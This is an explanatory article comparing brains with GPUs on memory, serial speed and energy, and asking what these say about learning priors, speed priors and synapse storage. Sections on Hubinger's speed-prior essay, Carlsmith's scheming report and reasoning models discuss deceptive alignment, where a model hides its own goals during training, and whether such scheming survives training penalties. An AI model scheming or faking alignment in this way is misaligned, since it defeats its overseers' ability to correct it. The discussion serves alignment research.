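# Brain efficiency compared with computers: memory, serial speed and energy as evidence about the brain's learning priors

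## Comparing a brain with a computer: the measures and the idea of a learning prior

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells and runs on roughly 20 watts. Like a digital computer, it stores and processes information, and people have compared the two since the early decades of computing. The computing pioneer John von Neumann estimated the brain's information rate in 1958. A brain stores far more than a computer chip, but the chip performs each step about a million times faster.

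Most people who compare brains with computers want to know when computers will match people, but a few want to learn about the brain itself. They reason that any learner tends towards solutions that its hardware can compute efficiently, so listing what a brain does efficiently and inefficiently should hint at the kinds of solution it tends to learn.

### Neurons and synapses, processors and memory chips

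A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and it maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the cell produces a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where an arriving spike can release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse. Experience changes these strengths, and neuroscientists attribute much of the brain's ability to learn to these changes.

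Olin-Ammentorp's review of brain-inspired hardware, *More than MACs* (2025), puts the number of synapses in a human brain between 100 trillion and a quadrillion, or around 6,000 per neuron. Most synapses are inactive most of the time. The average neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second and fires once every 1.4 seconds.

Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this scheme. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse. Real synapses are more complicated, because whether they release their chemicals is a matter of chance and their effect varies with recent activity. But weights and synapses are now close in precision. Engineers store weights in as few as 4 bits, and the variation in synapse size suggests that each synapse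 could hold about 4.7 bits.

The larger difference is how far the numbers are stored from where they are used. A conventional computer keeps data in memory chips and does its arithmetic in a processor, connected to them by a bus. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, describe the bus as the bottleneck of the design because it limits how much data can reach the processor at once and how quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, reduce this problem by using several levels of memory. The H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, has 50 megabytes of fast cache near its arithmetic units and 80 gigabytes of slower memory in the same package. Most of a large model's weights are stored in the slower memory and have to be moved whenever the chip uses them. A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, which engineers call processing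 in memory.

### Four measures

Memory capacity is the number of bits a system can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bits it can read from memory each second. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Serial speed is the number of steps a system can do per second when each step needs the result of the one before. It differs from the total number of operations per second. A thousand processors can do a thousand separate sums in the time one processor takes to do one, but they complete a chain of dependent sums no faster than one processor would. The length of such a chain is its serial depth.

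Energy per operation is the energy used by one basic step of computation. In a chip, that step is one arithmetic operation. In a brain, it is usually defined as one spike passing through one synapse.

Rough values for the brain follow from Olin-Ammentorp's figures, and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes specifications for its current Rubin GPU:

| Measure | Human brain | Rubin GPU |
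|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 59–590 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 40–400 terabytes per second | 19.2 terabytes per second |
| Serial speed | at most about 1,000 steps per second | about 1 billion steps per second |
| Energy per operation | 0.03–0.3 picojoules | 0.07 picojoules (4-bit numbers), 0.6 picojoules (16-bit numbers) |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The tenfold ranges for the brain all come from uncertainty about how many synapses it has. The brain's bandwidth figure counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one reading of that synapse, a convention that could reasonably be different. Serial speed compares a neuron's maximum firing rate with a round figure for processor clock speeds. This somewhat overstates the chip's advantage, because a processor does much less in one clock tick than a neuron does when it combines thousands of inputs. The chip's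 energy figures are the power of a 100-megawatt data centre divided by its peak output. Real workloads fall short of that peak, and chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while a synapse is counted as doing one.

### Why no brain equals so many computers

With these figures, the number of GPUs that match one brain depends on the measure. A brain has the memory capacity of 200 to 2,000 Rubin GPUs. One GPU has a million times the serial speed of a brain, and the two use roughly the same energy per operation.

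The result changes again when Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word. A person who talks at 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word, and AI language models on ordinary data-centre GPUs use less. The models use less only because they serve many users at once, so each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them. The brain's figure includes all 20 watts, which also support sight, hearing and the regulation of the body. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full amount because a brain cannot switch those functions off. This makes sense for measuring the energy a person uses while speaking, but less sense for measuring the energy that language itself requires.

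Published comparisons mostly use floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, which counts additions, multiplications and similar arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates for the brain from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an operation in a brain. Counting only spikes crossing synapses gives an estimate near the bottom of the range, while counting what it would take to simulate the chemistry inside the cells gives a far higher one. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ by one method and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead uses traversed edges per second, a measure of internal communication, and puts the brain less than ten times ahead of the supercomputers of the day.

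Some of the most striking ratios fail a simple arithmetic check. Jung and colleagues say the brain performs 10¹⁸ multiply-and-add operations a second at under one attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) each, which would make it eight orders of magnitude more efficient than the best supercomputers. But the brain uses about 20 watts, which at that rate is 20 attojoules per operation, and Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply at least 28,000.

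The most careful study of the FLOP/s question is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on the task needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would suffice, assuming adequate memory and bandwidth, and Carlsmith declines to call any of them the brain's equivalent. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks equal a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the brick bridge must do and how closely it must resemble the steel one. Similarly, the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks depends on whether any method is allowed, or only brain-like methods, or only methods that engineers could plausibly discover. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026)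 sets a "brain-equivalent" at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s purely as a reference unit, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

The memory comparison also depends on what is counted. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, estimates how much an adult has learned, rather than counting synapses. He guessed 10 gigabytes or less, and later raised that limit to 100 gigabytes. Either amount would fit in the memory of a single Rubin GPU, so by this measure the brain's several-hundredfold lead disappears.

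The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is also not a fixed property of digital machines. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), every two years the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold. Over a decade, that is about a 240-fold increase in arithmetic speed and a tenfold increase in bandwidth.

### What a prior is, and how hardware can impose one

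Someone asked for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 8 will probably say 16. The rule n² − n + 2 also produces 2, 4, 8, but continues with 14. A learner who says 16 prefers doubling to that polynomial, although both fit the data. A prior is this kind of preference for some solutions over others before the data distinguish between them.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses the broader term inductive bias, which machine-learning researchers define as anything, apart from the data, that influences the conclusion a learner reaches. In Bayesian statistics, inductive bias takes the exact form of a prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A gazelle that runs soon after birth has very strong inductive biases, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error depends much more on data.

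A learner's hardware can give it a prior without anyone writing one down. The learner can't use a program that needs more memory than the machine has, or more time than the task allows, however well that program fits the data. Among the remaining programs, pressure to save energy or answer quickly can lead the learner to favor those that take less energy or time to run. How hard a program is to learn matters separately, since a program can be quick to run and still hard to find.

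Griffiths argues that the brain's fixed processing power shapes how people think. People break problems into subgoals, for instance, because planning all the way to the end would take too much computation. Expert Go players sometimes find the moves of AI systems alien, and Griffiths suggests this is because those systems can pursue a small expected advantage many moves ahead with no subgoal in between.

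### Trading memory for time

Byrnes gives an example from programming. A boss demands a routine that calculates sin(x) in 2 clock cycles (ticks of the processor). That leaves no time for arithmetic, so the programmer has to calculate the answer for every possible x in advance and store the answers in a lookup table, from which the routine fetches the right one. If x is a 32-bit number, it can take about 4.3 billion values, and at 4 bytes per answer the table fills 17 gigabytes.

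The sine repeats every 2π, so with 10 cycles the programmer can first remove the whole turns from x and then use a table that covers only one turn. A table of 65,536 entries, about a quarter of a megabyte, is enough for four decimal places.

With 200 cycles there is no need for a table. The symmetry of the sine lets the programmer bring x between −π/2 and π/2, and then the sum

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

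gives four decimal places from five stored constants. Memory has fallen from gigabytes to a few bytes, and the number of steps has risen from 2 to something like 200. Byrnes chose the cycle counts loosely, and the table sizes depend on the precision the boss wants, but any reasonable choice gives the same trade.

The best version depends on the machine's speed. At a billion steps a second, 200 steps take a fifth of a microsecond, and using 17 gigabytes of memory to avoid them would be wasteful. At a thousand steps a second, a neuron's maximum rate, the same 200 steps take a fifth of a second, about as long as a person needs to react to a flash of light.

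The big table saves time in use but can take many examples to learn. A programmer can calculate its entries beforehand. A learner that had to fill it from experience, with no way to guess one entry from its neighbours, would need an example for every entry, whereas a handful of examples is enough to determine five constants.

Griffiths gives a case in which people use more moves to save memory. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and a gigantic lookup table could hold the shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet. They could hardly memorise the full table, because the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, and storing even one bit for each would take about nine thousand times the highest of Olin-Ammentorp's estimates for the brain's memory.

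### From cheap resources to favoured programs

The inference from hardware to prior has three steps:

1. Some resource is cheap for the brain.
2. Programs that use that resource freely, and spare the expensive ones, therefore cost the brain less.
3. The brain's prior therefore leans towards those programs.

Speed priors favour programs that need little computation. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) briefly suggests that they might come closest to the priors that natural selection imposed, because brains keep memory beside computation and are slow at serial work. The same argument can also apply to a single person learning over a lifetime, though evolution and lifetime learning need not favour the same programs.

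In the first step, "cheap" memory has to mean memory that is plentiful relative to the brain's other resources. Having a lot of memory for each step the brain can take would favor lookup, but having more memory than a chip would not be enough by itself. By the figures above, the brain holds at least 470 billion bits for every sequential step it can perform per second, and the Rubin GPU holds about 2,300. The brain's ratio of memory to serial speed is therefore about 200 million times the GPU's, a far wider gap than in memory alone, although using Byrnes's count of learned information would narrow it by a factor of several hundred or more.

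Memory and serial speed are the most discussed case, but there are others. Spikes use energy, which might favour programs that keep most neurons silent, and long connections take up space, which might favour programs whose parts communicate mainly with their neighbours. In each case, the first step is a question for physical measurement, the second is a question for the theory of algorithms, and the third depends on how brains learn.

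## The argument that slow brains with large memories favour fast programs

Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) weighs the reasons for and against training AI systems to prefer fast programs. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, counted the human brain among the reasons in favour. His argument fills one paragraph and has five steps:

1. Compared with a computer, a brain has a huge amount of memory within easy reach.
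2. A brain does serial computation very slowly.
3. Storing information is therefore cheap for a brain, and long serial computation is expensive.
4. If the brain's architecture acts as a prior over the algorithms it can learn, that prior leans heavily towards fast ones.
5. People generalise well and have fairly good values, so anyone who likes that result has some reason to like speed priors.

The brain's high ratio of memory to serial speed supports the first three steps. Step 4 is harder to defend because it draws a conclusion about learning from a fact about hardware.

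### What Hubinger wanted from a speed prior

Hubinger was looking for ways to train honest models. One of his two cases came from eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting truthful answers from a model that has information its questioners lack. Training might produce a "direct translator", which converts the model's information into answers, or a "human imitator", which predicts what a person would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers wherever people can check. But the imitator has to reconstruct a person's whole view of the world for each question, which seems to take a lot of computation, so penalising computing time might eliminate it.

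His other case was deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that training doesn't change those goals. Such a model has to work out that it should do the task before doing it. An honest model skips that reasoning and should run slightly faster.

Hubinger doubted that a preference for fast programs would decide either case. A usable prior has to penalize program length as well as running time, and the direct translator could be a much longer program than the imitator. A deceptive model with a memory could also work out once that it should behave well, store that conclusion and look it up afterwards.

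The brain offered a precedent, since a speed prior might already have produced capable creatures with tolerable values. Hubinger himself replied that human values may come from details hard-coded into the brain, and that without those details the brain's prior may not be worth having. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* adds culture as another possible source of those values. Hubinger found the brain more persuasive as evidence that a speed prior can lead to competence. Brains solve hard problems, but nobody knows how much of their success comes from a preference for speed.

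### Priors that charge for length, time or hardware

Let p be a program that is |p| bits long and runs for t steps. The simplicity prior gives p the weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string of data is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it, and no algorithm can compute this sum exactly. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in the 1960s.

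The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity, |p| + log₂ t, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time t to its length in bits |p|. Used as a prior, it gives each program the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) gave the family its name. It defines a prior using a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved that the resulting weight is 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. An extra bit cuts this weight to a quarter, while doubling the time still halves it, so the original speed prior penalises time less, relative to length, than Levin's measure does. It still counts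 as a speed prior because strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

Other speed priors use circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it is the closest match to serial depth. Hubinger notes that running time alone cannot define a prior. Adding instructions that never execute does not slow a program down, so infinitely many programs share each running time, and equal weights for all of them cannot add up to one. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. But it does so by reintroducing simplicity, since the number of gates is a kind of description length.

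A commenter on Hubinger's essay proposed a "realizable-speed" prior, which favours whichever algorithm would finish first if built under a chosen set of physical laws. In the commenter's example, gates and wires both take up space, and signals take longer to cross longer wires. A signal can reach a volume proportional to t³ in time t, so looking up one of n entries in a table takes time proportional to at least the cube root of n. If the machine also has to shed heat through its surface, the time grows with the square root of n. Large tables are therefore slow to use as well as long to write down.

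Which program is fastest depends on the machine running it. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives the example of checking whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with one tape needs about N log N steps for a string of length N, while a machine with two tapes needs about N. A speed prior for the brain therefore has to specify what a brain can do in one step.

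### Multiplying two-digit numbers

Suppose a learner needs the product of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 pairs, and the largest product, 9,801, fits in 14 bits. A complete table therefore takes 140,000 bits, and finding an answer takes 1 step. Suppose a general rule for multiplying takes 500 bits to write down and 20 steps to run. The table is 139,500 bits longer but saves 19 steps per answer.

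A linear time penalty gives each program the score |p| + c·t, where c is the number of bits each step adds. The table gets the lower score only if 19c is more than 139,500, so c has to be more than about 7,300 bits per step.

Under Levin's measure, the rule's 20 steps add log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and the table's single step adds nothing. But the table is 139,500 bits longer, so it would have the lower total only if the rule ran for more than 2^139,500 steps.

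The comparison comes out differently again for circuits. A standard circuit for multiplying two 7-bit numbers has about 240 gates, while one that stores 10,000 separate answers needs tens of thousands. Both are roughly 20 gates deep.

| Prior | Charge | Winner for two-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | length | rule |
| Levin's | length + log₂ of steps | rule |
| Schmidhuber's | 2 × length + log₂ of steps | rule |
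| Linear | length + c × steps | table, if c is above about 7,300 bits |
| Circuit size | gates | rule |
| Circuit depth | longest path of gates | about equal |
| Realizable speed | physical time to an answer | depends on the layout |

The table does worse under the last two priors as the numbers get larger. Its depth grows in proportion to the number of digits, whereas the depth of a good multiplying circuit grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from two-digit to four-digit numbers multiplies the number of table entries by 10,000, which under the realizable-speed prior multiplies the time to reach one by at least 22. Long multiplication needs only about four times as many steps.

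Hubinger had written that a strong enough penalty on depth produces a lookup table that memorises everything. The same commenter objected that this fails for functions with very shallow circuits. For example, a circuit can tell whether a number is odd from its last bit alone, while a lookup table has to use every bit. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are rarely that shallow, but multiplication is a counterexample.

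A learner could also store only the products of single digits, which takes 100 entries of 7 bits, and combine them with a rule. Suppose this program takes 1,200 bits and 10 steps. It is better than both the pure rule and the full table when the penalty per step is between 70 and about 15,400 bits. A small table with a short procedure is therefore the best of the three over most of the range in which speed matters. The Rubik's cube solvers in Griffiths's example use the same combination.

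### The price of a step

The brain argument therefore needs a rule for weighing memory against time, and Hubinger does not give one. He recognises this difficulty for speed priors in general. Several of his arguments begin with "there exists a speed prior such that", and he concedes that this is of little help to someone who cannot find the right one.

One way to set a rate from the hardware figures is to treat a machine's whole memory as worth one second of its serial time. A step is then worth at least 470 billion bits in a brain and about 2,300 bits on a Rubin GPU. At those rates, the brain should use the full table and the GPU should use the small table with a short procedure, so the brain should store more and calculate less than the GPU, as Hubinger's argument predicts. Even if the brain holds only the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated for what an adult has learned, a step is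 worth 80 million bits and the full table is still the better choice.

But there is no good reason to equate 10 gigabytes with one second of serial time. If 10 gigabytes is worth a day instead, each step is worth only about 900 bits, and the full table is no longer the better choice. A table also takes up memory permanently, while a rule takes up time only when someone uses it. Nineteen extra steps at a neuron's top speed take about a fiftieth of a second, which matters to someone who multiplies all day but hardly at all to someone who does it once a month. How many bits a step is worth depends on how often a skill is used, how urgent the answers are and what else the memory could hold. Even in the same brain, the number can be high for catching a ball and low for filling in a tax return.

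Carlsmith attempted a similar calculation for AI in his 2023 report on scheming, his term for deceptive alignment in pursuit of power. He imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input and needs at least ten of them to reason its way to a decision to deceive. That reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. The deceptive model might save parameters by having a simpler goal, but he estimates the saving at no more than 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter network. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

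This comparison also treats equal fractions of two budgets as equally valuable. The absolute amounts are ten steps and a million parameters, so Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if a step is worth more than 100,000 parameters. He calls the calculation hazy and invites readers who know more about network design to suggest a better trade-off between parameters and serial steps. He also warns that both effects may be too small to affect training.

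### Filling the table

Step 3 of Hubinger's argument covers the cost of holding a table but not the cost of filling it.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the information throughput of human behaviour is about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather at least a billion. At 10 bits a second, a person would need almost four hours to take in the 140,000 bits of the two-digit multiplication table, but only 50 seconds for the 500-bit rule. If each entry needed ten exposures, the table would take 39 hours. These figures assume that a teacher supplies the answers or the rule, and that the person wastes none of the 10 bits. They still show that a program a brain can run quickly can take it a long time to learn, which may be why few people know the table by heart.

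Without a teacher, a table can have the advantage over a rule. The learner has to find the rule among roughly 2^500 programs of the same length, and a rule that is mostly right may still give no correct answers, whereas a table improves with every entry.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) makes a related argument about gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks by many small corrections. Suppose one solution has two parts with 10 parameters each, and each part is useful by itself. Another solution has 20 parameters and is useless until all of them are right. If each parameter could take only two values, a learner guessing at random would have about 2,000 combinations to try for the first solution and about a million for the second. Training should therefore favour collections of shallow parts that work in parallel.

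In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a background pattern, and either was enough to identify the correct label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. In another experiment, on arithmetic, parts of the solution often appeared two or three at a time, whereas a purely greedy learner would have learned them one at a time.

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the most important prior for neural networks is how likely a function is under the random weights at the start of training. A short, fast function can still be improbable under this prior.

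This complicates any test of the brain argument. If people turn out to rely heavily on stored answers, slow neurons are one possible explanation. Another is that stored answers are easy to learn piece by piece, and that would be true of a fast machine too.

### Whether fast programs generalise

Hubinger's main objection to speed priors is that they favour memorising. A lookup table is fast, but it gives no answer for a case it does not contain. A fast program may also contain only as many copies of a repeated operation as the training cases needed, and then fail on a case that needs one more.

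He illustrates the problem with perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. During training, each sphere mostly collides with its near neighbours. The simplest program applies one collision rule to every pair of spheres, which takes 4,950 checks at each moment if there are 100 spheres. If each sphere only collides with six neighbours, a faster program can check just 300 pairs. That program predicts the training data perfectly but fails once the spheres mix.

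Hubinger's reply is that the failure may not be serious if training is varied and the prior also charges for length. A prior based on circuit size should still handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, and training data with plenty of mixing would teach the rest. He adds that nobody can implement the ideal simplicity prior, so it is the wrong standard for comparison. (He also discusses experiments on the size and shape of networks, which point in both directions.)

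The example also omits a method common in physics simulations, which is to divide the box into cells and check each sphere only against whatever is currently in the nearby cells. This is fast and keeps working after the spheres mix, but it takes more code than checking every pair. Speed in this case therefore reduces generality only if the learner uses a fixed list of neighbours.

Filan and colleagues proved that some speed priors generalise. A learner that uses Levin's charge to predict a sequence one bit at a time makes at most about 1.4 × (|p| + log₂ t) errors, where p is any program that prints the sequence and t is the time it takes. If a 500-bit program needs 20 steps for each bit it prints, the learner makes at most about 727 errors over the first million bits and 741 over the first billion, which a learner that only memorised could not do. They also proved a similar bound for Schmidhuber's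 prior on sequences without randomness, but for random sequences they have a guarantee only for Levin's charge.

The guarantee is strong because Levin's penalty for time is so mild. Suppose instead that each step of an answer adds a penalty of 7,342 bits, roughly the level at which the multiplication table starts to win. The 20-step rule then has a total penalty of about 147,000 bits, and the same reasoning allows about 204,000 errors, more than the number of bits in the table. The learner might make fewer errors, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will learn the rule before it could have memorised every answer. A prior that penalises time enough to favour large tables therefore loses most of the guarantee that would answer Hubinger's objection, while a moderate penalty that favours small tables and short procedures keeps more of it.

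How well a speed prior works also depends on what the learner has to predict. Hubinger points out that quantum mechanics is simple to state but very slow to simulate, so a simplicity prior suits fundamental physics better. By contrast, a talk on the speed prior published by Serious Science assumes that the program behind the whole history of the universe is a sample from a speed prior. Brains mostly have to predict animals, people and falling objects. Hubinger suggests that speed priors may suit living things, because evolution selected them to save energy, which tends to go with speed.

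### Evolution selects a learner

Even if a pressure for speed shaped the evolution of brains, it need not carry over to what each brain learns during its lifetime.

Hubinger had made the underlying point about AI in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The smallest circuit for a few tasks, such as classifying images according to examples supplied with each task, may be a table of ready-made answers. The table grows with every task added, while a circuit that learns from the examples stays the same size, so for a large enough variety of tasks the learning circuit is smaller. That circuit has to find a workable solution quickly, and the solutions it finds quickest may well be short and simple, but not necessarily the fastest to run.

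One commenter doubted that the best circuit would learn at all, because it could have good solutions built in, along with a set of conditions for choosing between them. Hubinger replied that, for the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, following the slope downhill should beat looking up the answer in a table, because there are so many such functions. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected a set of direct, specialised methods to beat general learning.

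The brain seems to have both inborn programs, such as reflexes, and learned ones, such as reading. For reading, evolution could at most have favoured a brain that learns quickly, and such a brain might prefer the programs that are easiest to find over the fastest ones. Step 4 therefore needs evidence about learning during a lifetime. Neurons are also slow while the brain learns, which could support the argument in a second way, but only through its effect on the time and other resources that learning takes.

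### Deadlines instead of prices

The argument does not need an exchange rate if running time is capped. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea SLT to AIT* (2025) sketches how ideal learning on recurrent neural networks, whose outputs feed back into them, could be equivalent to a simplicity prior over programs with caps on length, running time and memory. Bushnaq's later *From SLT to AIT* (2025) bounds the prediction errors of such learning, including errors on data unlike the training data.

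In the multiplication example, the 500-bit rule is the best choice when there is no deadline, because it is the shortest program. A cap of 10 steps excludes it, and the small table with a procedure becomes the best choice. A cap of 5 steps leaves only the full table. Using a cap requires specifying how much time the task allows, but not how many bits a step is worth. This version of the argument predicts that people tend to use stored answers when they have to respond at once, but it predicts much less about problems they can think over for an hour.

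A deadline also lets a program waste time on easier inputs, because it limits only the longest run. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) compares penalties on a program's longest and average running times, and for this reason favours penalising the average as a defence against deception. A brain probably faces both pressures, since some tasks have deadlines and time spent on any task delays the next.

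The question of slack now matters in practice for AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) guesses that the burden of extra thinking hardly matters for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from early 2025 that reasons at length. The post gives a 75% chance that further training with a mild penalty on length would fail to remove a habit of brief scheming if such a model started with one. But it argues that pressure on quick answers can still shape slow reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A brain likewise uses many of the same synapses for snap judgements and long deliberation, so habits formed under time pressure might spread to problems without it.

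Trainers can also penalize reasoning steps directly. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reach correct answers with less written reasoning. Its reasoning became 16% shorter on a hard mathematics competition, with slightly higher accuracy. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it became 30% shorter and lost 1% in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it became about 50% shorter with similar accuracy. The penalty therefore shortened reasoning most on the easiest problems. The model could have been recalling more or repeating itself less, and the length of its reasoning doesn't show which.

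*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) suggests a different way for depth to matter. It proves that adding layers to a certain kind of machine pushes its outputs towards those that a simplicity prior favours, but that with too many layers the outputs collapse to plain true or false. If something similar holds for brains, a brain that has time for only a few layers of processing would have a weaker preference for simple solutions, however scarce or plentiful memory is.

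## How much a synapse stores

The estimate used so far, that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, assumes that each synapse holds 4.7 bits. That number comes from 17 pairs of synapses in three rats. Estimates from other measurements range from under 1 bit to 4.6 bits per synapse. Estimates of memory based on what people remember are far smaller than any total for the whole brain.

### Two synapses with one history

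Most of the synapses that excite neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, sit on spines. These are tiny knobs on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. A spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse, so anatomists can estimate a synapse's strength from the size of its spine's head.

How much a synapse can store depends on how precisely the brain sets its size, as well as on the range of sizes. If the brain sets sizes only roughly, two spines of different sizes could represent the same strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure this precision using the occasional pairs of synapses that one axon forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so experience should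 give them the same strength, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets it.

The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. The block contained 287 complete spines, including 10 such pairs, and the team found 7 more pairs in two other rats. In a typical pair, the volumes of the two heads differed by about 12% of their average, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. When one axon met two different dendrites, the typical difference was about 55%, and the sizes matched no better than those of spines paired at random.

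The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two strengths as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which requires each level to be about 17% larger than the one below. The number of levels that fit into a 60-fold range is then

ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits. The 69% threshold is conventional in studies of perception, but it is lenient, because the observer still gets almost a third of the judgements wrong. A threshold of 76% gives 23 levels and 4.5 bits.

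The same laboratory later replaced this method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), which reanalyzed the first rat's 10 pairs and 288 spine heads. The median coefficient of variation for those pairs was 0.12. The researchers sorted the heads by volume and put heads in the same bin if they differed by less than that amount, which produced 24 bins. If every bin were equally common, knowing a spine's bin would provide log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Some sizes were more common than others, which reduced the average to 4.1 bits.

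The old method was sensitive to extreme values because it filled the whole range of spine sizes with levels, including parts of the range that contained no spines. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raised the old method's count from 26 levels to 39, but raised the new method's count only from 24 to 25.

Ten pairs from one animal is a small sample, and the standard error of the 0.12 estimate is 0.046. But the number of bits depends on the logarithm of the number of sizes, so halving the 24 sizes would remove only one bit. The sample is large enough to distinguish 4 bits from 1 in this patch of tissue, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

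### Other regions and other methods

Estimates differ even between neighbouring parts of the hippocampus. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found only 5 or 6 distinguishable sizes in the dentate gyrus, or 2 bits per synapse. The paired spines matched poorly, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.6, which means that one head typically had about two and a half times the volume of the other. Half an hour after bursts of stimulation that strengthened the synapses, they found 10 sizes and 3 bits, and after two hours, 8 sizes and 2.7 bits.

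The low figure may understate how precise these synapses are. Cells in the dentate gyrus are seldom active, so two synapses there may have had little shared activity to make them alike. If so, the method underestimates precision wherever neurons rarely fire.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, calculated how much information the spread of spine sizes could carry, without using pairs of spines. They used published sizes from mice, rats, cats, monkeys, humans and other mammals, and estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. For rat hippocampus they got 2.7 to 2.8 bits, compared with 4.1 from the paired spines.

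Much of that gap could come from one assumption. Karbowski and Urban had no measurement of how finely the brain sets spine size, so they derived a value from expected random fluctuations in actin, the protein that forms a spine's internal skeleton. Changing this value by 50% changes the result by up to 40%, enough to raise 2.8 bits to 3.9.

They also found more information in spine length, 4 to 5 bits on average, than in spine volume. But in the pairs Bartol and colleagues examined, the necks, the stalks connecting the heads to the dendrite, did not match in length. So a feature can vary widely, and score highly on this kind of measure, without recording anything about a synapse's history.

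The same problem may affect volume. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses connected the same two cells. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either "small" or "large", with continuous variation within each group. Two synapses joining the same cells were usually both small or both large, but within each group their exact sizes were unrelated. The finer variation may therefore be mostly noise. Consistent with this, spine sizes keep fluctuating even when experimenters block neural activity.

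On that reading, a synapse stores about 0.8 bits, which is the information in a choice between two sizes when about 77% of synapses are small and 23% are large.

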